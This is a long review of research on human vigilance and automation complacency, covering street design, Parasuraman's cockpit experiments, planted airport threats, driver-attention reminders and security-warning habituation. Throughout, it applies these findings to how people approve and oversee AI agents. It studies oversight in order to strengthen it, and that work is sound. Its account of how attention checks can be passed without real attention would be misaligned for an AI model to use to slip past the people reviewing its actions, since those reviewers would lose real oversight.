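Blind people object to losing the kerb because of a danger that attention cannot remove. They use the kerb to find their way and to know where the traffic begins. On a level surface, they may walk into the path of vehicles with no cue to be careful.

Designers can replace the kerb with textured paving, but whether it works depends on the surface and its width. Childs and colleagues tested several surfaces with 106 visually impaired people and 77 people with limited mobility. An 80-centimetre-wide strip of raised bumps did best. In the visually impaired group, 99% detected it, and everyone in the other group managed to cross it. When the strip was half as wide, 19% of the visually impaired group missed it. People may miss even the wider strip more often on a crowded street than in a test. In MVA's interviews, visually impaired people preferred raised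 kerbs, while people with other disabilities preferred a flat surface.

British guidance had become more permissive. The government's 2007 manual for residential streets recommended shared space only where traffic was light. A 2010 companion manual for busier streets dropped that condition. In 2011 the Department for Transport published national guidance that it called evidence-based, drawing on the MVA study. Moody and Melia accept parts of it, such as the advice that traffic volume and speed affect how comfortable pedestrians feel, but they reject its claim that removing boundaries tends to slow drivers. MVA had found lower speeds on streets with fewer boundaries, but engineers may have been more willing to remove boundaries where traffic was already slow. MVA had also left narrowed or curving carriageways out of its analysis, although these slow drivers too.

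In July 2018 the department asked councils to pause level-surface schemes and withdrew the 2011 guidance. In September it explained that the pause applied to busy places such as high streets and town centres, not to quiet residential streets with very little traffic.

### Near misses in Italy, pictures in Ireland

Crashes are so rare on most streets that researchers may wait years for enough of them to study. Orsini, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *Before-after safety analysis of a shared space implementation*, counted near misses instead. They filmed a street outside a kindergarten in the Italian village of Sambruson di Dolo for a few hours on one day in October 2017. They filmed it again on one day in November 2020, after the municipality had removed the pavements and road markings from part of the street.

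The researchers used the film to work out, moment by moment, where each vehicle and each pedestrian or cyclist would go if both kept their speed and direction. When the two paths crossed, they calculated how many seconds remained until the second one would reach the crossing point. A low figure meant there was little time to react. They counted an encounter as a conflict if the figure fell below the threshold given by their method, which was 1.6 seconds for the first day and 1.7 for the second.

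They then estimated how many crashes such conflicts would lead to. The expected number of crashes from *n* conflicts is *n* × 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* is larger when the conflicts stay further from a collision. On the first day, before the change, there were 8 conflicts and *k* was 10.9. On the second day, after it, there were 5 conflicts and *k* was 11.3. Scaled up to the busy hours of a school year, the expected number of crashes fell by 53%, from 0.86 to 0.40.

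That estimate rests on thirteen conflicts, split 8 to 5 between the two days. If each conflict had been equally likely to fall on either day, a split at least that favourable would occur about 29% of the time. Orsini and colleagues say the case is mainly a demonstration of their method. They had no comparison street, and the second day fell during the pandemic, with 19% fewer vehicles passing the kindergarten.

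The municipality had also added a raised pedestrian crossing, a 20 km/h limit, benches and flower boxes. Speeds in front of the kindergarten fell from just over 30 km/h to about 26 km/h, but they rose at a sharp bend, where removing the pavement had widened the road. Near the raised crossing, speeds almost halved, and drivers let the other person go first in 40.8% of encounters, up from 15.6%. Within the shared space, that share did not change significantly.

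Orsini and colleagues came close to measuring attention when they counted how often drivers gave way in encounters where the vehicle was on course to pass first. Drivers slowed and gave way in 3 of 20 such encounters before the change and in 7 of 24 afterwards. A driver who does this has probably seen the other person and decided to let them go. But the counts are small, and they include the area around the new crossing, so the clearly marked crossing may have contributed as much to the improvement as the absence of markings elsewhere.

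In *Perceptions of safety, fairness and risk in road spaces shared by pedestrians*, Fox, Timmons and Lunn (2026) report an Irish experiment that tested clear marking on its own, though only in pictures. They use "shared space" loosely, for places such as pedestrian crossings, roundabouts and turns across cycle lanes, and not for streets without kerbs. The 1,600 participants saw images of six places in Dublin, each in one of four versions chosen at random, and rated how dangerous each place looked to a pedestrian, cyclist or driver.

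Clearer separation mostly made places look safer. Where cars turned left across a cycle lane, bollards made the road look less dangerous to both cyclists and drivers. Removing parked cars beside a pedestrian crossing had a similar effect on pedestrians and drivers. But at a bus stop where a cycle lane ran behind the waiting area, a sign warning of a €40 fine for failing to yield made the place look more dangerous, and people expected no more cyclists to yield than they did with a ramp and an ordinary sign.

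One version of the roundabout had separate cycle lanes and obvious crossings for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists thought it safer than a plain roundabout, while drivers thought it more dangerous. Participants also expected about 6.4 drivers in ten to yield there, compared with 3.7 at the plain one. If drivers behaved as people expected, a designer could add boundaries to make drivers uneasy and spare pedestrians the anxiety that Moody and Melia found in Ashford. But Fox and colleagues measured impressions, and people can overestimate or underestimate danger. In London, collisions between cyclists and pedestrians are rare at bus stops of this type, yet many older and disabled people consider them unsafe.

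### Whether caution lasted in Sweden

At 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The change made every familiar street uncertain at once, so it offers a test of how long caution lasts. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, an account written soon afterwards by Baldwin, an American official, describes two predictions. Some people expected accidents to jump and then slowly decline. Others expected them to start at a moderate level, rise for a while as people relaxed, and then settle.

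Neither prediction quite came true in the first two months. Fatal accidents were far below the average for the season, while accidents of all kinds were about average. Injuries to people on bicycles and mopeds were above average in the first few weeks. Traffic was slightly lighter than usual, but not by enough to explain the low number of fatal accidents.

Besides switching sides, the government had cut the limit in towns from 50 to 40 km/h and set limits of 90 on motorways and 60 on other roads, raising the last to 70 after two days. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings in the first days. The authorities had begun to raise the limits again by the end of October, so lower speeds and fresh caution faded over much the same period. Lower limits can prevent injuries even without novelty. Roosmark and Nilsson (1973), in *The effect of the 70 km/h speed limit on road accidents*, found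 that a 70 km/h limit on Swedish roads reduced average speeds by 5.7 to 10 km/h, and that injury accidents fell more than damage-only accidents. Accidents increased on roads that kept a limit of 90.

Swedes made many mistakes even while they were being careful. A survey for the commission that ran the change found that the average driver drifted back to the left at least once. About twice as many pedestrians as before looked first in the wrong direction when they stepped off the kerb. They knew about the danger but looked the wrong way out of habit. Others may have made up for these errors, since for a few weeks every driver had reason to expect mistakes from everyone else.

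The evidence that accidents later returned to their old level is weaker than the evidence for the fall. Wilde relied on such a return when he argued for a fixed target level of risk. MoneyWeek's *3 September 1967* reports that insurance claims fell by 40% and returned to their previous level after two years. Popular Science gives 1,313 road deaths for 1965 and 1,077 for 1967, but Sweden only switched sides of the road two-thirds of the way through 1967. It also reports that total deaths crept up again in later years while deaths per car kept falling. Accidents could have risen because more Swedes bought cars, even if drivers were no less careful.

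There is also a reason to think that the 1967 switch to driving on the right made Swedish roads permanently safer. Almost all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which gave drivers a poor view past the vehicle in front when they drove on the left side of the road. *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety* (Roesel, 2017) estimated the effect of this mismatch. It built a comparison from other European countries whose accident figures matched Sweden's after 1967, when all of them drove on the right, and measured how far Sweden had differed from it before the switch. It found that driving on the right lowered the risk of death, injury and accidents by about 30%.

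Roesel's estimate complicates both readings of the insurance figures. If a better view of the road alone cut accidents from 100 to 70, then caution, lower speeds and everything else explain only the further drop to 60, or about 14%. More traffic and less care would then have had to raise accidents by 43% to bring them from 70 back to 100 within two years. That is a large rise, so either the claims are a poor measure of accidents or Roesel's estimate is too high. The fall in fatal accidents in the first two months is consistent with a burst of caution, but also with lower speed limits and a better view of the road.

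### Slower drivers and more attentive ones

Speed is the main reason it is hard to tell from any of these streets whether drivers became more attentive. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and about half that from 30 km/h. To stop within the shorter distance from 50 km/h, the driver would have to react in roughly a quarter of a second, which hardly anyone can do. A street that slows traffic from 50 to 30 km/h will therefore prevent many crashes even if its drivers are no more attentive than before.

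Drivers may slow down because they are paying more attention, as Monderman believed, but a roundabout or a narrow entrance slows distracted drivers too. So the fall in crashes at the Laweiplein is poor evidence that uncertainty keeps people alert, though it is good evidence that a busy junction can work well without signals. Firth studied British junctions where councils had switched off the signals without rebuilding anything. Queues shortened markedly, but many pedestrians felt unsafe, and at the site with the most pedestrians, 75% wanted the signals back. The trials were too short to measure any effect on crashes.

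To measure drivers' vigilance on a street, researchers would need a rare event that drivers could notice or miss. They might have an actor approach the kerb from behind a parked van, and film how soon each driver's foot comes off the accelerator. They would need to compare drivers who arrived at the same speed on a shared street and a conventional one, so that slower driving isn't mistaken for alertness. They would then have to repeat the test a year later with people who drive there every day, because newcomers are most likely to find the street uncertain.

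## Experiments on people who monitor automated machines

In the early 1990s, a group led by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman at the Catholic University of America in Washington counted how often volunteers in a flight simulator missed engine faults that a computer monitoring the gauges had also missed. The computer's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and kept changing for others, which makes the experiment one of the closest laboratory tests of Monderman's belief that uncertainty keeps people attentive.

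### A steady computer and a changeable one

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which twenty-four adults did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and served as backup for a computer that monitored four gauges.

A gauge's pointer drifted away from the middle sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The researchers told the volunteers that the computer was not completely reliable, but also told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

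Some volunteers had a computer that always caught 14 of the 16 faults, and others had one that always caught 9. For a third group, the computer alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. This third group did not notice significantly more of the faults the computer missed than the others did in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block, and after forty minutes they were noticing more than 80%. The volunteers with a steady computer kept missing most of them. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, a collection of reports from this research, says they noticed about 32% on average, although they had noticed over 75% of faults when they watched the gauges without the computer.

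Both groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the extra attention did not harm their other work. Parasuraman suggested that people who use a machine that never changes form an opinion of it early and stop revising it. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. The volunteers who were used to a steady computer then noticed more faults than before, but still fewer than the others.

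This supports the idea that unpredictability preserves attention, but the changeable computer caught fewer faults than the better of the steady ones, averaging 72% against 87.5%. If its overseers noticed 80% of what it missed, computer and person together dealt with about 94% of faults. A steady 87.5% computer whose overseers noticed only 32% of its misses would have dealt with about 91.5%. With equally inattentive overseers, a steady computer that caught 92% would have matched the changeable one. Parasuraman and colleagues do report better joint performance with the changeable computer, but half of the people in the steady group had a computer that always missed seven faults in sixteen.

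When a computer failed at a steady rate, volunteers noticed about the same share of failures whether it failed twice or seven times in ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered but the number of failures did not. But the experiment had only 24 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both computers failed far more often than anyone would tolerate in a cockpit. The researchers suspected that a 99% reliable computer would produce the same complacency, but they did not test one.

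The result also depended on the volunteers having two other jobs to do. The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), adds a second experiment, which brings the total to 40 people. When watching the gauges was the only task, volunteers detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. So people could monitor a machine whose reliability was constant, but they stopped looking over at it when they had other work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who use AI agents also have other work, because they pursue a goal of their own while they oversee the agent.

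Some failures are also harder to notice than others. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman's group automated one of the three jobs at a time, built small errors into the automation, and asked people afterwards what they had noticed. People reported half of the errors when the computer was steering the target and let it drift visibly off centre, but a quarter when it was managing the fuel and switched pumps off late.

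### Ten minutes of doing the job by hand

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried to keep the people monitoring a machine alert by taking the automation away for a while and then bringing it back. This is more practical than making a good machine erratic, which few engineers would do.

The volunteers did the same three jobs for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group had to watch the gauges without the computer for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been missing too many failures had to do this. A third group kept the computer throughout. An early report of this design, in Morrison's collection, had 18 volunteers who were not pilots. All three groups noticed about 35% of the computer's failures in the first forty minutes. The first two groups noticed about 62%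 once the computer was back on after the ten minutes by hand.

The benefit faded over time. In one experiment in Morrison's collection, volunteers noticed about 60% of failures in the first ten minutes after the computer took over again, against 30% in the comparison group, but the gap then narrowed. A second spell by hand, half an hour after the first, kept detection above its earlier level. A small group of experienced pilots showed the same pattern with higher detection rates. They had noticed about 70% of faults by hand and about 55% with the computer, and a manual spell helped them too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, also concludes that experts become complacent as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

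It is hard to tell why the manual spell worked. For ten minutes the volunteers handled every gauge fault themselves, so they practised the task, encountered many more faults than usual, and had a reason to look at the gauges. Any of these could have helped. Planted faults might work as well as manual work if the benefit came from the number of faults, but they might not if it came from the practice.

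Switching too often between manual and automatic control may worsen performance. In another of the experiments, volunteers could hand the joystick task to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in twenty minutes. Performance was worse when there were more switches, though the decline was somewhat smaller when the volunteers chose when to switch. These results were preliminary, and people who were struggling may simply have handed over the task more often.

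### Why people miss rare targets

Parasuraman's volunteers saw a failure at least twice every ten minutes. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe studied how well people find things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did, though the pictures were no harder. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

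In a 2007 follow-up that used X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed more targets when targets were rare because they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one, not because they had become worse at telling targets from clutter. They missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms. In related experiments, people also gave up each search sooner when targets were rare.

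Wanting stronger evidence is not foolish in itself. Let *b* be the base rate, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a person should report a target only when what they see is at least *k* times as likely with a target present as without one, where

*k* = ((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (*F*/*M*).

If both errors are equally bad, *k* is 1 when half of the bags contain a weapon and 99 when one in a hundred does. But if a missed weapon is 99 times as bad as a needless search, *k* should be 1 even when weapons are that rare. People seem to adjust to how rare the target is without adjusting enough for how bad a miss would be. Several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to persuade or nudge people into using a better threshold failed.

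The method that worked was to give people short bursts of search in which targets were common and tell them after each answer whether they had been right. Afterwards people kept to the better threshold for a while, even though targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped. Wolfe and colleagues later tried this, in a 2013 paper, with 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who also missed more weapons when weapons were rare and did better after a burst of common ones. The ten minutes of manual control in Parasuraman's simulator similarly gave people a run of faults to deal with and visible results when they got one right.

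Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that some misses happen because people who have answered "no" a hundred times in a row sometimes press "no" before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, most of the prevalence effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that many misses remained with harder images, such as X-rays of bags. Letting people correct an answer therefore helps those who saw the target too late, but not those who never saw it.

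### Planted threats in airport X-rays

Airports routinely give their screeners this kind of practice. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report the threat see a message that it was fictitious, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it. Supervisors can see how often each screener catches the planted images. Some researchers want to plant errors in the work of AI agents in the same way.

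Planted images measure screeners' attention well, since the airport knows exactly how many there were. It is much harder to establish whether they also make screeners better at finding real bombs, because real bombs are too rare to count. The case that they do rests largely on laboratory findings such as Wolfe's, which support it only partly. If the software adds a threat to one bag in fifty, the base rate is 2%, still in the range where Wolfe's volunteers missed many targets. The immediate feedback may therefore help more than the extra targets.

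Screeners may also get better at spotting the planted images in particular. A pasted-in gun can look slightly wrong, for instance by sticking out of the side of a suitcase. A screener who has learned such signs will score well but may be no better at finding a real weapon.

The deception also has drawbacks. Suppose one bag in a million contains a real bomb and one in fifty contains a planted threat. A screener will then see 20,000 planted threats for every real bomb, and has good reason to assume that any threat is a test. To deal with this, the software displays a message as soon as the screener reports a planted threat, so a reported threat with no message is real. This fails if screeners start to treat finds as a formality, or if the message comes late.

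False alarms are another drawback. Jeremy Schwark and colleagues took deception further in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) by telling volunteers that they had missed targets when they had not. The volunteers then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. If screeners at a checkpoint pulled aside 10% of harmless bags instead of 5%, staff would have to search 500 more bags by hand for every 10,000 harmless bags, which would take 25 hours at three minutes each. Staff who found out that their employer had invented mistakes might also stop believing the feedback, which would then no longer help them correct real ones.

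### Buttons on trains and reminders in cars

Railways have long used a simpler check, meant only to detect whether the driver is incapacitated. The oldest kind is a pedal or handle that the driver must hold down to keep the train from braking. In January 2003, a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the weight of the driver's legs kept the pedal in place. The train derailed on a curve at high speed, and the driver and six passengers died.

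A vigilance device requires a new response from the driver at intervals. A light comes on, then a buzzer sounds, and the brakes go on unless the driver presses a button. A collapsed driver cannot press it, so the device would brake the train in a case like Waterfall. But a drowsy driver can learn to press the button without looking at the track. Many versions restart the timer whenever the driver moves the throttle or the brake, since those movements are evidence that the driver is driving. This also spares a busy driver some unnecessary presses.

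The Automatic Warning System on British trains sounds the same horn for a caution signal as for a stop signal, and the driver cancels both with the same button. On a busy line, a driver may cancel one caution after another and then cancel a stop warning out of habit. An AI agent's approval prompts have the same defect when the key a user has pressed to allow forty test runs also allows a deletion.

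Cars that steer themselves for long stretches but still need an attentive driver have brought the problem to ordinary roads. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used a self-steering system before. The car checked that drivers were paying attention by sensing slight turns of the wheel. If it sensed none for a while, it showed an icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, then finally slowed down and turned off automated steering for the rest of the trip.

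| Measure | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned how to answer the car's reminders and used the time in between for other things, although the second row alone would suggest that they had become more attentive. Film from inside the car shows that, around the first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share they spent looking away from the road, not counting looks at the car's display, rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder stopped. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if you train people to think that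 "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

The timing of the reminders varied with the road and what the driver was doing, and the car sometimes skipped stages. Drivers adapted anyway, so this much unpredictability was not enough to keep them watching. A less predictable schedule might have made it harder to fit in a text message between reminders, but drivers could still have ended each reminder with a nudge.

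The sensor sometimes failed to detect a hand on the wheel, and some drivers satisfied it with a knee instead. The driver already had a hand on the wheel in 52% of the first-stage reminders with usable film and in eight of the nine lockouts that could be checked. The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked towards the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder but 56% of the time while it was showing, because they were reading the display.

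The study had only 14 drivers, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The footage covers only the seconds around each reminder and often doesn't show where the driver was looking. Nobody drove the same car with the reminders switched off, so the study doesn't show whether drivers would have been less attentive without them.

A companion study of 29 people driving Volvos, which IIHS describes alongside the Tesla results, did compare assisted with unassisted driving. All its groups ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more when the assistance was on. One group, which drove after Volvo updated its reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. The researchers had also changed how they recruited drivers, so the update may not have caused this. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports an earlier comparison,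 in which drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention over a month of driving with Volvo's system.

Carmakers can watch the driver's eyes instead. Subaru's system uses a camera to check that they are open and pointing at the road, so an attentive driver does not have to do anything extra. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports a survey in which nearly nine in ten owners with the feature said they used it most or all of the time. Harkey called such acceptance "a bit surprising" in IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*. The survey suggests that people will tolerate interruptions that come mostly when they are not paying attention, but it did not measure whether the feature made anyone more attentive. Many other cars have weaker checks, and IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that many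 did not adequately monitor whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take control.

Another option is to have the driver do some of the driving. Some cars stay in assisted mode when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch the assistance off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people hesitate to step in if they have to switch the system back on each time. The survey is weaker evidence than Parasuraman's experiment, because the owners had chosen different brands and were describing what they would do, but it also supports leaving people part of the task.

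### Proof of presence and proof of understanding

Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A car can only infer it from behaviour, and some behaviours are much less informative than others.

| Check | What passing it shows | How a person can pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal held down | Something is pressing on the pedal | The weight of an unconscious driver's legs |
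| Vigilance button | The driver can notice a signal and move | Habit |
| Steering-wheel sensor | Something turned the wheel slightly | A nudge with a knee |
| Camera on the driver | The eyes are open and face the road | Looking ahead while thinking about something else |
| Planted threat | The screener recognised this image as a threat | Learning what planted images look like |

The first four checks show only that the driver is present, because the driver can pass them the same way whatever is happening on the road. To test whether the driver understands what is happening, a check must require a response that is right in one situation and wrong in another. Parasuraman's volunteers, for example, had to press the key for the gauge that had drifted, so they had to know which gauge it was.

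Suppose half of an agent's users understand what a command will do. If everyone presses "allow" regardless, the chance that a user who pressed it understood the command is still one half. If the agent instead asks a question with four plausible answers, and users who understand always get it right while the others guess, 80% of those who answer correctly will have understood. If the right answer is already on the screen for anyone to copy, the figure returns to one half.

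Even a good question tests users only on what it asks about, and they may answer it from the agent's plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers trust an agent's plan to describe accurately what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A developer who relies on the plan can answer a question about the next step without looking at anything else, so the answer will be wrong whenever the plan is wrong.

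## Field studies of security warnings and medical order confirmations

Web browsers and hospital computers prompt people to confirm risky actions far more often than any laboratory could, and they record the responses. These prompts interrupt people who are trying to read a page or treat a patient.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted how people responded to 25,405,944 security warnings in Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome in the spring and early summer of 2013. Each warning filled the page and let the user go back or continue to the site. Some appeared for sites on a list of pages that install malicious software or trick people into giving away passwords (phishing). Others, called certificate warnings, appeared when the browser could not confirm a site's identity. That can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection,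 but it can also mean that the site's owner let a certificate expire.

| Warning | Continued past it in Firefox | Continued past it in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unconfirmed certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings, which surprised specialists who had read the earlier laboratory studies. In two of those studies, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through Firefox certificate warnings similar to those used in 2013. But in one of the two, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

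Far more people continued past certificate warnings in Chrome, which required one click, than in Firefox, which required three. Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks caused the difference. For malicious software and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet more people continued in Chrome. Of the people who made the first two clicks past Firefox's certificate warning, 84% made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as often as they have to. The researchers had no figures for how many people gave up between the first click and the second, so the extra effort may have put some people off at that stage.

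Other differences in design probably mattered more. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Chrome did not let people continue past warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures excluded warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers.

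Firefox also stored exceptions, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone encounters two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first, and clicks through to the second on nine visits. Firefox records one warning heeded and one ignored, a rate of 50%. Chrome records nine ignored out of ten, or 90%, for the same behaviour. The approval rates of two AI agents can differ for the same reason if only one of them stores which commands its user has already allowed.

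The browsers also differed in which decisions they left to the user. When a well-known site carried an advertisement from a malicious address, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which people who trusted the site may not have believed. Firefox blocked only the advertisement, without asking the user. Akhawe and Felt think this is why the share of people who continued past Chrome's malware warning varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, while Firefox's rate hardly changed.

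People choose their browser, so these comparisons are not experiments. Firefox's certificate figure also comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions. Stronger evidence that design matters comes from Google's redesign of Chrome's certificate warning, which used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. The share of people who heeded the warning in everyday use rose from 37% to 62%. A redesign like this can make people safer even if they don't understand the danger any better.

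### What a click reveals

A person who clicks past a warning may have ignored it, or may have read it and had a good reason to continue. Clicks past malware warnings are easy to interpret because nearly every warning was correct, so continuing was nearly always a mistake. Clicks past certificate warnings are harder to interpret because many of the warnings may be false alarms, and a careful user would continue past those too.

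Of the people who continued past Chrome's certificate warning, 47% clicked within 1.5 seconds. Those who left took 3.5 seconds to reach the same share. People were also quickest to continue past the most common certificate error, an issuer that the browser did not recognise. This error made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and people continued past 82% of them. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people continued past 57% of those. Akhawe and Felt see this pattern as a sign of fatigue. But someone who opens the same office server every morning may know the warning is harmless and need only a second to dismiss it. An expired certificate is more surprising because the site used to load without a warning.

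Some clicks on security warnings are hard to explain as reflexes. The last dialog in Firefox's warning had a box, ticked by default, that stored the exception permanently. People unticked it 21% of the time, and they cancelled the dialog 15% of the time. But hardly anyone looked for more information. People pressed the help button on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the sample opened Firefox's "Technical Details". If an agent put the number of files it was about to delete behind a "details" link, very few users would probably see it.

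Researchers have to ask people what they took in, because a record of clicks shows only what they chose. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) asked participants about the dialogs that websites use to request consent to cookies, small files that can track visitors. Participants who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more uses of their data than those who did not. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen, and regretted it more often.

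### A new dialog that looks like an old one

Users can bring habits from other software to a new prompt. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions with different wording and buttons. Polite wording made people less likely to agree, though the researchers had expected the opposite based on social psychology. Button labels that stressed a free choice also reduced consent.

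Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to years of software licences, which had taught people to press "accept". The more closely the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly, and a polite request looked less like one. They used response time and whether people opened the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones. The blind acceptance is striking because people who install a privacy tool presumably care more than most about what they agree to. An agent's first approval prompt may therefore get a habitual answer if it looks like every other box with an "allow" button.

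### Measuring habituation

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal, is hard to detect from clicks alone, because people may have other reasons for clicking faster. Researchers at Brigham Young University measured it more directly by scanning people's brains while they looked at security warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling after that. Activity fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

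Testing whether attention recovers overnight requires sessions on more than one day. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated each warning's severity. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half varied, appearing with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

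The eye tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye rests on one spot and takes in detail. The average fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline but didn't increase the overnight recovery.

People don't normally rate 160 warnings a day in a scanner, and they can look at a warning without heeding it. So Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on people's own phones. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions that the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone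 at any time, or sell their browsing data, and used a quiz to check that they knew the list. The students believed that the store had nothing to do with the researchers, so the danger seemed real.

The 102 students who took part on at least half of the days saw about five permission warnings a day, far fewer than users of many AI agents see. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

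None of the apps did any harm, so the students may have rejected fewer of them because they had learned that the store was safe, or because they were bored. But both groups had the same harmless experience, so the 21-point difference between them at the end came from the warnings' appearance. The cause of the 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings is less clear. The analysis covers only the apps that students should have rejected, so it doesn't show whether the changing warnings made students better at telling these apps from acceptable ones, or just more willing to refuse.

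A rest seemed to help here too. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high on the first risky warning after a break of a day or more. But the data were compatible with anything from no recovery to a nearly fivefold rise in the odds, so the evidence for a rest is weaker than the evidence for varying the warning.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that single-session experiments are a fair guide to what happens over a week. This gives more weight to an older online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% of people noticed the change at once. The developer whose forty-first approval prompt is for deleting `data_old` is in much the same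 situation. Changing the appearance of every prompt might help for a while, but it would draw as much attention to the fortieth test run as to the deletion. An agent could instead reserve one unusual appearance for deletion prompts, as long as deletions were rare enough for it to stay unusual.

### Orders for the wrong patient

In an American hospital, a junior doctor ordered 70 mg of methadone, a strong opioid, for an 87-year-old woman. The doctor had meant to order it for someone else on the same list. A pharmacist approved the order, and a trainee nurse working under supervision gave her the drug. Staff later found her without a pulse and had to put her on a ventilator. Classen and Adelman (2016), in *A National Web Conference on Assessing Safety Risks Associated With EHRs*, use the case to show how an order can pass several checks when nobody asks whether it is for the right person. (EHRs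 are electronic health records.)

Staff seldom report placing orders for the wrong patient, so Jason Adelman and colleagues searched computer records for orders that a clinician had placed, cancelled within ten minutes, and placed again for a different patient within the next ten. They telephoned the clinicians soon afterwards and found that 170 of 223 such events had involved an order for the wrong patient. They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals had placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the estimate from voluntary reports had been about nine a year for an average hospital.

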